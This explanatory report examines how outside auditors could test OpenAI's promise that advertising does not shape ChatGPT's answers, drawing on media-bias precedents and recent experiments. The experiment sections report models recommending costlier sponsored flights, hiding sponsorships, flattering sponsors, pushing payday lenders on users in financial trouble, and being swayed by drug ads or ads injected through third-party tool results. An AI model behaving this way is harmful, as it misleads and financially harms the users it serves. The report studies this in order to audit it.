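Anthropic and Perplexity have chosen to keep ads out of their products. Anthropic says other companies might reasonably decide otherwise and does not call for a ban. Hitzig would prefer companies to cover the cost of free users with profits from other customers. Failing that, she wants oversight with real authority, "not a blog post of principles", or an independent trust or cooperative that controls users' data and has a legal duty to act in their interests. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* mentions Swiss data cooperatives as her model. These last two ideas would do more to limit how companies use personal data than to protect the answers.

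Schneier and Sanders want Congress to create rights over personal data and an agency to enforce them, and they want governments to build publicly run AI models. The proposal most relevant to answer independence is that governments require companies to disclose paid endorsements. This rule would catch a company that hid a payment for a mention, but it would be harder to apply to a preference that a model acquired in training without any paid agreement.

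The NYU centre and dfewer come closest to asking for an audit of the answers. Both want the law to require independent audits and to prohibit hidden commercial influence on what an assistant says. The centre would also separate the staff who optimise ads from those who work on alignment (making a model serve human interests). dfewer also wants the separation built into the software, and wants regulators to treat undisclosed influence as deceptive marketing. The proposal is based on net neutrality, the principle that a network operator should not manipulate traffic for commercial gain.

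dfewer's proposals stem from the complaint that OpenAI's promise is "a marketing pitch, not an obligation", and that OpenAI has not committed to keeping it in future. The second part is unfair, because OpenAI lists independent answers among the things that "will always remain true". But dfewer is right that OpenAI has not explained how it audits the independence of its answers over time, or what independent verification would look like.

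Wu and Bao want governments to write the rules, companies to make commercial influence visible, and researchers to build the tests. They also want AI systems to record which source each part of a reply came from. An auditor could use this record to see where sponsored text in the model's input had shaped an answer, but not to detect a preference the model acquired in training.

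## The case that outsiders can test the promise

Auditors think outsiders can test the promise by collecting many answers. As critics point out, someone who asks ChatGPT about mattresses once cannot tell a paid preference from an honest one. But someone who collects a thousand answers might be able to, because a preference too slight to notice in one reply can still show up in the totals. Advertisers' money can mislead users only by changing the answers they read, whichever channel it goes through, so outsiders can look for its influence in those answers without the company's help and without seeing the model's instructions or training data.

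The promise is difficult to test because answers differ for many reasons besides advertiser relationships, including the quality and fame of the brands. Researchers have faced the same problem with magazines, newspapers and search engines, some of which made very similar promises.

### How an algorithm audit works

An algorithm audit tests an automated system by giving it chosen inputs and comparing the outputs. Auditors usually have only black-box access, meaning they see the inputs and outputs but nothing in between. Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021), in *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, trace the method to field experiments of the 1970s. Later, Devah Pager had male testers apply for jobs in the United States, varying their race and whether their CVs included a criminal record. Her experiments revealed systematic racial discrimination without requiring access to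 employers' files.

The simplest way to audit a chatbot is with scripted queries. A program sends the same list of questions repeatedly and stores the replies. This is inexpensive, and other researchers can easily repeat it. But ChatGPT can draw on a user's past chats, so a program asking from a blank account may not get the answers a regular user gets.

Sock puppet accounts can build up a history before the test. Researchers have used them on YouTube and TikTok, with a script deciding what each account watches. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, object that accounts following fixed rules can be too predictable to stand in for real people. Matias and colleagues warn that a platform may also treat simulated users as fraudulent. The auditor would then be measuring how the platform handles suspected bots.

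Volunteers avoid both problems. In *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, Robertson, Lazer and Wilson audited political queries on Google Search with a browser extension that collected result pages from survey participants, who were real users with real histories. But volunteers are expensive to recruit, and researchers can't control how they differ from one another. People who see a lot of mattress ads may also ask different questions about mattresses, and that alone could change the answers they get.

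Morosini and colleagues tried to combine the realism of volunteers with the control of sock puppets by having a language model run each account. They gave the model one of 14 personas based on American census and political survey data. It then read posts on the social network X and decided, in character, whether to like them, follow their authors, read the replies or move on. Each persona had 80 accounts, which the researchers divided at random into a baseline group and three groups that differed from it only in the age, gender or location that X could see. Writing b for the persona's behaviour, s₁ and s₀ for two versions of the profile, and Y for an outcome such as the share of political posts, they wanted to estimate

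E[Y | s₁, b] − E[Y | s₀, b]

Because the behaviour is the same on both sides, any systematic difference must come from how X responds to the profile.

The 1,120 accounts ran for 24 days from the American election of November 2024 and recorded more than 200,000 views of posts. Changing the profile made little difference on average across all personas. It sometimes had an effect within single personas, in different directions, and there were about twice as many statistically significant effects as chance would produce. About half of those effects are therefore probably flukes, and it is hard to know which. Even so, an audit of chatbot ads that relies on averages could miss a tilt that reaches only some kinds of user.

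### Magazines that recommended their advertisers' funds

In 1996, *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* printed statements from editors of several American personal finance magazines that advertisers had no influence over what they published. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2006) tested that claim from outside in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*. They examined articles from 1997 to 2002, looking at mutual fund recommendations in *Money*, *Kiplinger's* and *SmartMoney*, and at mentions of funds in *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal* columns. They also bought a market research company's estimates of how much each fund company spent on ads in each publication each month.

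*Money* published an annual list of 100 recommended funds. A fund had a 3.0% chance of making the list if its company had spent more than $1 million on ads in *Money* over the previous year, and a 1.3% chance if the company had not advertised there. This gap alone doesn't prove that advertising influenced the list, since better or better-known funds may both advertise more and earn more recommendations. *Consumer Reports*, which accepts no ads, also tended to recommend funds from companies that advertised more than average.

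Reuter and Zitzewitz therefore compared funds with the same investment objective in the same month, and adjusted for past returns, fees, size, independent ratings and mentions in the other publications. They also adjusted for each company's total advertising spending. This let them test whether ads in a particular magazine predicted recommendations in that magazine.

Reuter and Zitzewitz found that advertising influenced fund recommendations at all three magazines. At *Money*, where a fund typically had a 0.5% chance of being recommended, an extra $1 million of advertising raised each fund's chance by 0.2 percentage points. They estimated that eight or nine of the 100 funds on the magazine's list owed their places to advertising. At *Kiplinger's* and *SmartMoney*, a little over a fifth of the predicted recommendations changed when they removed the effect of ads from their model.

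They found no such pattern at the newspapers. The estimate for the *Wall Street Journal* was precise and very close to zero, and the one for the *New York Times* was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Fund companies supplied 15% to 28% of advertising revenue at the magazines but only 3.8% at the *Journal* and 1.1% at the *Times*, so the difference is consistent with influence growing with dependence on an advertiser. But the comparison is imperfect, because the *Journal* column mostly reported news about funds and rarely recommended any, and the *Times* data came from a single Sunday column.

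Reuter and Zitzewitz also checked whether fund companies were simply advertising in the magazines whose readers already liked them. They used a company's spending in the other two magazines to predict its spending in the one under study, and got similar results. They also found that companies that began advertising in *Money* in the six months before the list came out were more likely to appear on it than those that did not. They concluded that the magazines had favoured advertisers, consciously or not, but conceded that they could not be certain because nobody had assigned the advertising at random.

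Readers seem to have lost little, since the funds that were included because of ads went on to earn about the same returns as the funds they displaced. Advertisers still benefited, because a positive mention in one of the magazines was followed by new investment worth 7% to 8% of the fund's size over the next year. An audit that looked only for bad recommendations would have missed this bias. A chatbot could show the same bias by choosing advertisers' products when several options were about equally good, and that would still break a promise that ads do not influence answers.

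### Missing recalls, retasted wine and fake reviews

Advertisers can also benefit from what a publication leaves out. In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, Beattie and colleagues studied how American newspapers covered car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. The newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised in them more regularly over the previous two years.

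Studying recall coverage helps separate the influence of advertising from the effect of a car's popularity. Car makers want less coverage of their recalls, but readers want more, particularly if they own the car. If a newspaper carried many ads from one manufacturer because its cars were popular locally, reader demand should have led to more coverage of that manufacturer's recalls. An auditor could similarly ask a chatbot about products with known safety problems and check whether it mentions those problems less often when the maker advertises.

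Wine ratings show how favouritism can get around a safeguard. *Wine Spectator* says that it tastes wines blind, so its critics should not know whose wine they are rating. In earlier work that Reuter and Zitzewitz summarise, Reuter found that the magazine's advertisers received slightly higher ratings than other producers, after adjusting for the ratings in *Wine Advocate*, which takes no ads. About half of the difference was associated with *Wine Spectator*'s selective retasting of advertisers' wines, and the rest may have reflected an honest difference in taste between the two magazines. Selective retasting could favour advertisers even if every tasting was blind, because someone chose which wines to retaste.

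OpenAI's firewall is a similar safeguard in that it could work as described and still leave advertisers other ways to influence answers. Reuter found the gap in the ratings, and got some idea of its source, without inside access to *Wine Spectator*.

Businesses on review sites can also cheat without the platform's help. Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied the incentives that lead businesses on the review site Yelp to post fake reviews of themselves or their competitors. A restaurant that buys ads might also be more willing to fake reviews, so advertisers could have better ratings than other restaurants even if Yelp treated them all alike. To find out whether Yelp favours its advertisers, a researcher has to examine something that Yelp decides, such as which reviews its filter hides. Chatbot auditors have the same problem, because companies that pay for ads may also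 work harder on generative engine optimisation, which means designing web pages that chatbots are likely to cite.

### Tests on search engines

Search engines are a closer precedent because researchers can query them directly. In *Hard-Coding Bias in Google "Algorithmic" Search Results*, Edelman (2010) compared Google searches with and without a trailing comma. When he searched for "acne", the most prominent links led to Google Health, the company's own service. Those links disappeared when he added the comma, although a trailing comma normally made little or no difference to ordinary results. The same thing happened with stock symbols and Google Finance.

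Edelman inferred that Google's staff had set these results by hand for exact search terms and had not thought of the versions with commas. He reported that searching for any of the 2,642 topics in Google Health's own index put Google Health at the very top, while any small variation removed it. An ordinary website ranks well for only some terms, and usually ranks for close variants too. He also quoted Marissa Mayer, then at Google, who had said in 2007 that when the company launched Google Finance, "we did put the Google link first."

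The test caught a crude kind of favouritism toward Google's own services and preferred partners, not toward companies that bought ads. Edelman disclosed that he consulted for Google's competitors. He also accepted that special boxes, such as maps and videos, often vary from one search to the next. The Google Health links could be seen as such a box, which would make the finding less damning, but Mayer's remark supports Edelman's view that Google deliberately put its own services first.

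Alam and Downey's 2014 paper, *Analyzing the Content Emphasis of Web Search Engines*, tested for subtler bias in news searches. Over 138 days, the two researchers sent the same queries to Google and Microsoft's Bing. They had no neutral search engine as a standard, so they measured whether each page ranked higher on one than on the other. For 11 product names, including Gmail and Xbox, they compared these rankings with how favourable the pages were to the product. They found no significant evidence that either engine promoted good news about its own company's products. The test was small, with 20 pages per product in each of two samples, and the two researchers agreed only moderately when they judged the same pages.

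Alam and Downey did find that Google and Bing each tended, relative to the other, to favour pages carrying its own company's ads. The correlation between doing better on Bing and carrying Microsoft ads was 0.05, against −0.01 for Google ads, on a scale where 0 means no relationship. The difference was very small, though too large to put down to chance. It may not have been deliberate, because Bing tended to favour large news outlets and Microsoft's own msn.com, and a preference for certain sites could produce this pattern without anyone considering the ads. Alam and Downey also counted links to a company's own services, such as YouTube, as ads.

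### What a chatbot auditor has to do without

Reuter and Zitzewitz could identify advertisers because anyone can see and measure print ads. ChatGPT's ads appear in private conversations, and an auditor's accounts will be shown only some of them. If the auditor never sees a mattress brand's ads, that brand will be placed in the comparison group as a non-advertiser. If the chatbot favours that brand too, the difference between the groups will look smaller than it is. The auditor also can't tell from seeing an ad how much the brand spent or when it started advertising, and the magazine study relied on both.

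It is hard to compare ChatGPT's answers from before and after ads arrived, because they vary with the user, the wording of the question and chance, and most of them are never published. A magazine, by contrast, prints the same text for all its readers, and libraries keep it. Someone who starts an audit in December 2026 can't establish which mattresses ChatGPT was recommending in January unless somebody saved enough of its answers at the time.

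The auditor also needs some idea of which product deserves the recommendation. Reuter and Zitzewitz chose mutual funds partly because returns and fees are easy to compare. As a contrast, they imagined a magazine, *Muscle Cars*, that gave General Motors better reviews than Toyota. General Motors might also advertise there more, but only because the magazine and its readers like muscle cars. Mattresses and running shoes are more like muscle cars than mutual funds. An auditor can partly avoid this problem by asking questions that have a clear best answer, such as which shop sells a particular shoe for the lowest price.

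### Asking the same question again

Chatbots are easier to audit than print publications in one respect, because anyone can query them at will. *Money* published its list once a year, and nobody could ask its editors to rewrite it as if a certain fund company had never advertised. An auditor can ask a chatbot the same question a hundred times in an afternoon, which makes counterfactual prompting easy. A single comparison like Edelman's comma test would not work, since a chatbot's reply can change by chance, but enough replies to each version of a question would average out that variation.

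Matias and colleagues showed how much outsiders can learn when they control the inputs. During the 2018 US midterm campaign, volunteers posted 477 computer-generated ads on Google and Facebook to see how the companies enforced their rules on political advertising. Google made no mistakes, while Facebook wrongly blocked 4.2% of the ads, including 17.5% of those for government websites, though the researchers found no political bias in its errors. The researchers knew what each ad contained and what the rules allowed, so they could tell whether Facebook had a good reason for blocking it.

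An auditor could test whether paying OpenAI changes ChatGPT's answers by buying ads through OpenAI's self-serve Ads Manager. The auditor could advertise a small brand in randomly chosen weeks and check whether ChatGPT recommended it more often in those weeks. This would provide the random assignment that Reuter and Zitzewitz lacked, and it would help show what ChatGPT would have said without the payment, which asking more questions cannot do. The auditor would learn little about how ChatGPT treats a large advertiser whose business OpenAI is anxious to keep, and would miss a bias that took months to enter the model through training.

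Even a sound result may not last. Matias and colleagues point out that companies can change their software so easily that an audit may never find a stable pattern, and they see this as a reason to make audits cheap enough to repeat. An auditor of ChatGPT would have to rerun the same questions after each new model, and preferably between releases.

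## Whether models favour an advertiser once an ad is in their input

An auditor who buys ads and watches ChatGPT's answers is testing whether the firewall lets advertising into the model's input. How much this would matter depends on how the model responds to the ad, and it would be harmless if the model ignored it. Outsiders can study how models respond without OpenAI's help, because developers can use many chat models through a programming interface and write the whole input themselves, including the system prompt that ChatGPT's users don't see.

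The input might contain an instruction to favour sponsors, or an ad with no instruction about it. Developers train models to follow the system prompt, so a model that promotes a sponsor when told to may only be doing what its operator asked. If the only change is an added ad, any difference in the answer comes from the ad.

### A booking assistant told to favour sponsors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant. In the system prompt, they told each model that the company had deals with certain airlines and asked it to prioritise those airlines' flights. They worded this request as a suggestion, so that a model could put the customer first without disobeying an order.

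Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) later repeated the experiments and described them in detail in *Just Ask for a Table*. A user wants to get to Mumbai, and the model is given two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one costing $1,200 to $1,500 and another costing $500 to $700. Each trial draws three sponsoring airlines at random, so a model's general preference for one airline cannot explain the results.

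Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of user and reasoning setting (whether the model worked through the problem before replying). Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, Qwen-3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Two rewordings of the instruction made no significant difference.

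The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to well-off users (64.1% on average) than to disadvantaged ones (48.6%). The prompts hinted at how well-off the user was through details such as occupation. Only eight of the 23 models recommended the flight to disadvantaged users more than half the time. Reasoning widened the gap. The rate for well-off users rose by about 17 percentage points, and the rate for disadvantaged users fell by nine, though the fall was too uncertain to rule out no change.

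Gemini 3 Pro was among the models most sensitive to the user's wealth. It recommended the sponsored flight to 74% of well-off users, but the April 2026 preprint gives both 27% and 0% for disadvantaged users. The model's overall average of 37% fits the 0% figure. Either way, an auditor who tested Gemini with only one kind of user would get a misleading answer.

The flights were otherwise comparable, so even a rich customer gained nothing from paying the extra $700 or so. Preferring the pricier flight is easier to defend when the customer is rich, since the money matters less to them, but Wu and colleagues question whether an assistant should look after people less carefully because they seem able to afford the higher fare.

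Wu and colleagues' main results give only the rate with the instruction, so these percentages don't measure recommendation skew. Measuring it would also require running the same trials without the instruction. Presumably few models would recommend a flight at twice the price unless asked to, so most of the 83% for Grok is probably skew, but the experiment doesn't establish how much.

### Seven conflicts of interest

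The choice between two flights is one of seven situations in which Wu and colleagues expect a company's interests to conflict with a user's. They based these situations partly on American advertising law and partly on the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in a cooperative conversation try to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the other person needs. In each situation, the option that suits the company breaks at least one of these norms.

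| Situation | What would suit the company | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar products, with the sponsored one dearer | Recommend the sponsored one | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time |
| The user asks to buy from a seller that is not a sponsor | Bring up a sponsored alternative | Every model did so at times, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did |
| The assistant describes both products | Lie about or flatter the sponsored one | No factual errors found, but Grok 4.1 Fast flattered the sponsor in at least 93% of cases |
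| The assistant mentions a sponsored product | Leave out the sponsorship | 65% of the time on average |
| The sponsored product has a drawback, here its price | Leave out the drawback | 21% of the time on average |
| The assistant can do the task itself | Send the user to a sponsor's service | All solved the task, but Grok 4.1 Fast also promoted the service in 47% of replies |
| A sponsor's service would probably harm the user | Recommend it anyway | Nine of ten models did so at least 60% of the time |

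In the second to fifth situations, the user asked to book with a specific airline that wasn't a sponsor. Mentioning an alternative isn't always a disservice, since a good travel agent might do the same, but the sponsored flight cost far more and the models often didn't say it was sponsored. Wu and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether a reply flattered the sponsored flight or left out its price or the sponsorship.

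Claude 4.5 Opus did comparatively well at resisting the sponsor when choosing a flight, and almost never flattered it. But when it brought up a sponsored flight, it failed to disclose the sponsorship at least 95% of the time. The preprint is inconsistent about how often the model brought one up. The text gives 28% for disadvantaged users and 50% for well-off ones, while the detailed results range from 56% to 90%.

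In the sixth situation, the user asked for help with a maths problem and the sponsors were study services such as Chegg. GPT-5.1 never promoted them, although it had mentioned sponsored flights in most of its bookings. In the last situation, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. The system prompt included an instruction to promote the lenders only when necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted them in at most 1% of replies, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen-3 Next reached 100% in some conditions.

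Following instructions can't easily explain all of these results, because the models behaved differently when given the same instruction, which they were equally free to ignore. The lender results are particularly hard to excuse because the instruction told the models to consider the user's benefit.

### Weighing the customer against the commission

Wu and colleagues then varied the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000 and the company's commission from 1% to 20%, to see which of the two the models responded to. They fitted this equation to each model's choices:

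P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ)

Here cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and non-sponsored flights, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. α measures the model's general leaning towards sponsors, β how much it weighs the cost to the user, and γ how much it weighs the company's income. For example, if the sponsored flight costs $1,300 and the other costs $600, the extra $700 is 35% of a user's wealth if they have $2,000, but only 0.35% if they have $200,000.

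Most models leaned moderately or strongly towards sponsors whatever the flight's cost or the commission. They were usually less likely to recommend the sponsored flight when it would cost the user a larger share of their money. They responded less strongly and less consistently to the commission. Wu and colleagues note that some models may already have recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly raise the rate.

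Because of this pattern, auditors could miss favouritism if they look for a link with ad spending, as Reuter and Zitzewitz's magazine study did with fund companies. If an AI company put its sponsors' names in a system prompt, the model might favour a small sponsor about as much as a large one. Comparing advertisers with non-advertisers would be safer.

The models recommended the more expensive flight 21.4% of the time on average when the user could afford only the cheaper one, and 31.5% of the time when the user could afford neither. With reasoning on, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight to 93.3% of disadvantaged users who could afford neither.

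Wu and colleagues told each model to act only for the customer, only for the company, or for both equally. Most models shifted in the intended direction, though many only partly. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended sponsors at sharply higher rates in almost every case, often above 90% even when told to serve only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning recommended sponsors much less under all three instructions. A company therefore can't assume that telling a model to serve the user will cancel out an instruction about sponsors in the same system prompt. It has to test the combination on the model it intends to use.

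### Repeating the experiment, and asking for a table

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which they said were the only two of the original 23 models still available. They ran 100 trials per model for each experiment, varying the type of user, the reasoning style and the wording of the instruction. On average, the open-weight models chose the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the two OpenAI models chose it 53.0% of the time.

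Maier and colleagues conclude that the original study's central claims hold up. Their results support this in that every model recommended the expensive flight in a substantial share of trials, from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. But only three of the 12 models did so more than half the time, compared with 18 of 23 in the original study. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the newer set consists mostly of smaller open models, but it is too strong to say that most models favour the sponsor most of the time.

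The match on individual models may also be looser than Maier and colleagues suggest. For GPT-3.5, they treat Wu and colleagues' α of about 0.85 as a raw value and use σ to convert it to a probability of 70%. That is nine points above their own result of 61%. But every α that Wu and colleagues report lies between 0 and 1, and they describe these figures as base recommendation rates. The figures are probably already probabilities, which would make the gap about 24 points.

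Small choices in the software can overturn the result. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, the sponsored flight seemed to win only 4.7% of the time, when they had expected about 65%. The model they used as a judge had a limit of 64 tokens and used all of them on reasoning before it could give a verdict, so the software recorded every trial as unclear. In another run, the judge could see the tested model's private reasoning as well as its reply. It counted the word "sponsoring" in that reasoning as disclosure to the user, so the measured concealment rate was 3% instead of around 96%.

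Either mistake would have made the models look almost free of commercial bias. An audit of a live assistant could go wrong in the same way, and the company would have little reason to question a favourable result. Auditors should keep every reply in full, as Maier and colleagues did, so that others can judge them again.

Maier and colleagues also tested four additions users could make to their messages to protect themselves. The best was a request, about thirty tokens long, for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. It cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% among the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero among the two OpenAI models. This may be because a table puts the two prices next to each other, but the experiment doesn't isolate the reason.

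Asking for a comparison table helps only if the model has honest information about both flights. If payment had already removed the cheaper flight from the search results, the table would leave it out. Auditors who request only comparison tables could also find almost no favouritism in a model that favours sponsors in ordinary conversation, so their test questions need to resemble what people really ask.

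The payday-loan result looked even worse the second time, when GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 trials and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. But Maier and colleagues scored these replies by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", which would also catch a reply that warned against such loans. They checked 30 replies by hand and put the overcount below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to support that estimate. Even if the check found no errors, the true error rate could be close to 10%.

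### A drug ad placed before a medical question

The best evidence on how models respond to an ad with no instruction attached comes from medicine. Mahmud Omar of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and colleagues published *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence* in The Lancet Digital Health in November 2026. They tested 12 models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 33 clinical scenarios and collected 258,559 responses in four experiments.

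In a test described in Infobae's *Anuncios de medicamentos pueden influir en los consejos médicos de la IA* (2026), each model received a case written by a doctor, either alone or immediately after a clearly labelled ad for a real drug. The patient's details and the treatment options stayed the same. Because only the ad differed, this is a very clean form of counterfactual prompting.

In the main test, the model had to recommend one of four named drugs. It picked the advertised drug 35.0% of the time without the ad and 47.6% with it (HealthDay, *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices*, 2026). The difference, 12.6 percentage points, is the quantity Qiu and Mei's formula defines.

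Even without the ad, the models picked the drugs that the researchers had chosen to advertise more than 25% of the time, the rate expected from choosing at random among four drugs. Without that comparison, someone might have attributed the whole 47.6% to advertising.

Some cases were also much more extreme than the average. In four of the combinations of model and scenario, out of at most 396, the advertised drug went from never being chosen to being chosen every time. These complete reversals were rare, but a patient asking one of those questions would have been recommended a different drug because of the ad. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds*, the researchers' earlier public report found the largest average shift in Google's models, followed by OpenAI's, and comparatively little in Anthropic's.

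The ads did not clearly increase recommendations for supplements without good evidence or for plainly inferior drugs. There may have been a small increase, but the contrast with the main result suggests that the ads mostly swayed choices between acceptable treatments. Omar said he was surprised by "how reasonable the answers often appeared" (HealthDay, *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns*, 2026).

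Checking whether the advice is sound would miss this kind of influence, as it would with the magazines' fund recommendations. The harm to patients is therefore uncertain, and Omar and colleagues did not examine whether the altered recommendations affected prescriptions, costs or health.

Some of the responses were free text, and only 29.9% of these acknowledged the ad. Those that chose the advertised drug included 52.7% of the ad's claims, compared with 19.4% in the others. Some of this gap would exist even if the ad had no influence, because an answer that recommends a drug will mention its benefits, and an ad usually lists the same ones. Even so, an auditor who buys ads could put an unusual but true claim in them and look for it in the answers.

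### How a label might count against the sponsor

*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier controlled experiments in which sponsored tags, list positions and promotional wording changed which products and tools AI agents chose. These changes do not necessarily favour the advertiser.

A "Sponsored" label alone could lead a model to treat a product with suspicion, while offering no reason to choose it. The ads in the drug study had a label but also made claims in the product's favour, so the results combine any effects of the two. Researchers would have to vary the label and the claims independently to separate their effects. Instructions might also change a label's effect. For example, a model told to work for a booking platform might treat sponsored options with less suspicion.

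An auditor should therefore check whether advertisers fare better or worse in the answers. If the chat model had information about which brands were advertising and treated them less favourably as a result, ads would still be influencing the answers, contrary to OpenAI's promise.

### What these experiments mean for the firewall

The laboratory results make OpenAI's separation of ads from the chat model more important, because they show that models' answers change without that separation. If a company let ads into the input and relied on the model to ignore them, the ads would probably change the model's recommendations. The company also couldn't rely on the model to warn users, because the models in both main studies often didn't mention the sponsor or the ad.

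The experiments can't show that ad text reaches the chat model in ChatGPT or any other live assistant, because the researchers put the instructions and ads into the input themselves. OpenAI says it keeps ads out of the input by default, and the experiments can't test that claim. Headlines about drug ads influencing AI advice can easily give the impression that the experiments found ads reaching the models in live assistants.

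Sharing an ad through "Ask ChatGPT" is the situation in ChatGPT that most resembles the drug study. A user who shares an ad for one mattress and then asks which mattress to buy may get an answer that favours it. OpenAI promises neutrality here, and the drug study gives a reason to test that promise separately. The test would be fairly easy, because the auditor can ask the same question with and without sharing the ad. The result might differ from the drug study's, since OpenAI could instruct or train ChatGPT to treat shared ads with caution.

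These studies also do not test most of the other channels. Wu and colleagues used only prompts, and they suggest reward-based training and direct changes to a model's internal activity as methods for future work. They also call for tests with retrieval, tools and memory, all of which a live assistant may use. A model that does not favour a sponsor named in its system prompt might still favour one that always appears first in its search results.

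### Ads that arrive through other companies' tools

Some ads already reach models without passing through the assistant's own ad system. Pouryousef and colleagues studied the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI agents to use outside services. A server run by another company describes the tools it offers, such as a product search. The agent's model picks a tool and fills in the request, and the server's response goes into the model's input. Any ad in that response therefore reaches the model, whereas OpenAI's firewall is meant to keep ChatGPT's own ads out of the model's input.

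In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues contacted 332,130 server addresses, of which 101,363 responded and listed what they offered. They sent harmless test queries to tools that only look things up. They found evidence of ads on 579 servers, or 0.57% of those that responded, and saw ads in the results from 226. Ads were rarer in the packages that people install on their own computers, appearing in 52 of 122,656.

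These are counts of servers, not users, and a few popular shopping tools could deliver more ads than hundreds of obscure ones. Another 159,724 addresses required a login, so Pouryousef and colleagues could not see what they return and treat their figures as a lower bound.

Most of the ads the researchers could trace came from the servers' own operators rather than advertising networks, and most of those were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission when someone buys. An affiliate link need not change the answer, because the operator may add it to a result that would have appeared anyway. Paid placements are more worrying because they can change which products the model sees and in what order. The researchers attributed only 197 ads on nine servers to operators selling such placements.

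The servers often matched ads to the query. Repeating a question returned almost the same ads, but changing the topic, or asking about the same topic with an intention to buy, changed many of them. The labelling within each tool stayed the same. Only 9.3% of 6,499 ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the reason for showing the ad. Almost two-thirds of the links didn't show their destination, so a model would have to open them to find out.

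A model can't discount an ad it can't recognise. Even when the server labels the ad, the user will learn of it only if the model passes the label on, and the flight and drug experiments give little reason to expect that. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that servers attach a standard note to each paid item, naming the advertiser and the commercial relationship. The app could then show the note to the user directly, whatever the model wrote. This would depend on the operators being honest, although an app could check the notes against the commission codes in the links.

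Pouryousef and colleagues traced the ads only as far as the model's input and did not measure how often agents passed them on or acted on them. If an assistant did recommend a product because of such an ad, the money would have gone to the tool's operator, not the assistant's maker. OpenAI could truthfully say that it had not been paid for the recommendation, even though advertising had shaped the user's answer. An auditor who finds that an assistant favours certain brands should repeat the questions with outside tools switched off before blaming the company's own ads.

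## Whether a test can tell payment from popularity

Even with outside tools switched off, an assistant may recommend a brand first because it is well known, not because it pays. In the flight and drug experiments, the researchers chose which products to promote, but on a live service brands choose whether to advertise, and an assistant would recommend many of those advertisers anyway.

### The effect an auditor wants

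Suppose a mattress maker buys ads in ChatGPT for a week. Y(1) is the chance that ChatGPT recommends its mattress that week, and Y(0) is the chance that it would have done so if the maker hadn't paid. The effect of the payment is Y(1) − Y(0), but the auditor can observe only one of the two and has to estimate the other from different brands or weeks.

The obvious estimate comes from brands that don't advertise. If E stands for an average over brands, the gap between the two groups is

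raw gap = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | advertiser] + { E[Y(0) | advertiser] − E[Y(0) | non-advertiser] }

The average before the plus sign is the recommendation skew. The part in braces is the lead advertisers would have had if nobody had paid, which is called selection bias. It comes from confounders, factors that affect both whether a brand advertises and how often the assistant recommends it. Fame would usually make the lead positive, so the raw gap would exaggerate the skew. The lead could also be negative and hide a real skew, for example if struggling brands advertised to make up for poor reviews.

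This definition also counts an indirect effect that most people wouldn't consider a broken promise. Ads may lead people to look up a mattress and write about it, and ChatGPT may later find what they wrote. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) measured something similar for unpaid recommendations by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Among people who had shown no recent interest in a brand, the share who searched for it on Google in the week after a recommendation was 4.3 percentage points higher than in comparable earlier weeks. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, a company that tracks how assistants affect shopping. They did not study ads, but a large campaign could plausibly draw enough attention to change what ChatGPT finds on the web. An auditor can limit this problem by studying small campaigns over short periods.

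### Why advertisers would do well without paying

OpenAI's first advertisers were mostly large companies. In February 2026 they included Target, Ford and Adobe, and had to commit at least $200,000, according to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*. The head of Adthena, which tracks brands in AI search, said OpenAI had approached only Adthena's largest clients. OpenAI later opened its Ads Manager to American advertisers of all sizes and dropped a $50,000 minimum, according to Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S*. The typical advertiser has therefore probably become less famous during the year. An auditor who tracked the average advertiser's share of recommendations from month to month could see it fall even while OpenAI was favouring advertisers more.

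Advertising also tends to coincide with other publicity. OpenAI's *Creating campaigns for ChatGPT Ads* advises advertisers to consider product launches, promotions and holidays when they choose their dates. A mattress maker that follows this advice may start its campaign in the same week that reviews of its new model come out. If ChatGPT then recommends the mattress more often, the reviews may be the reason.

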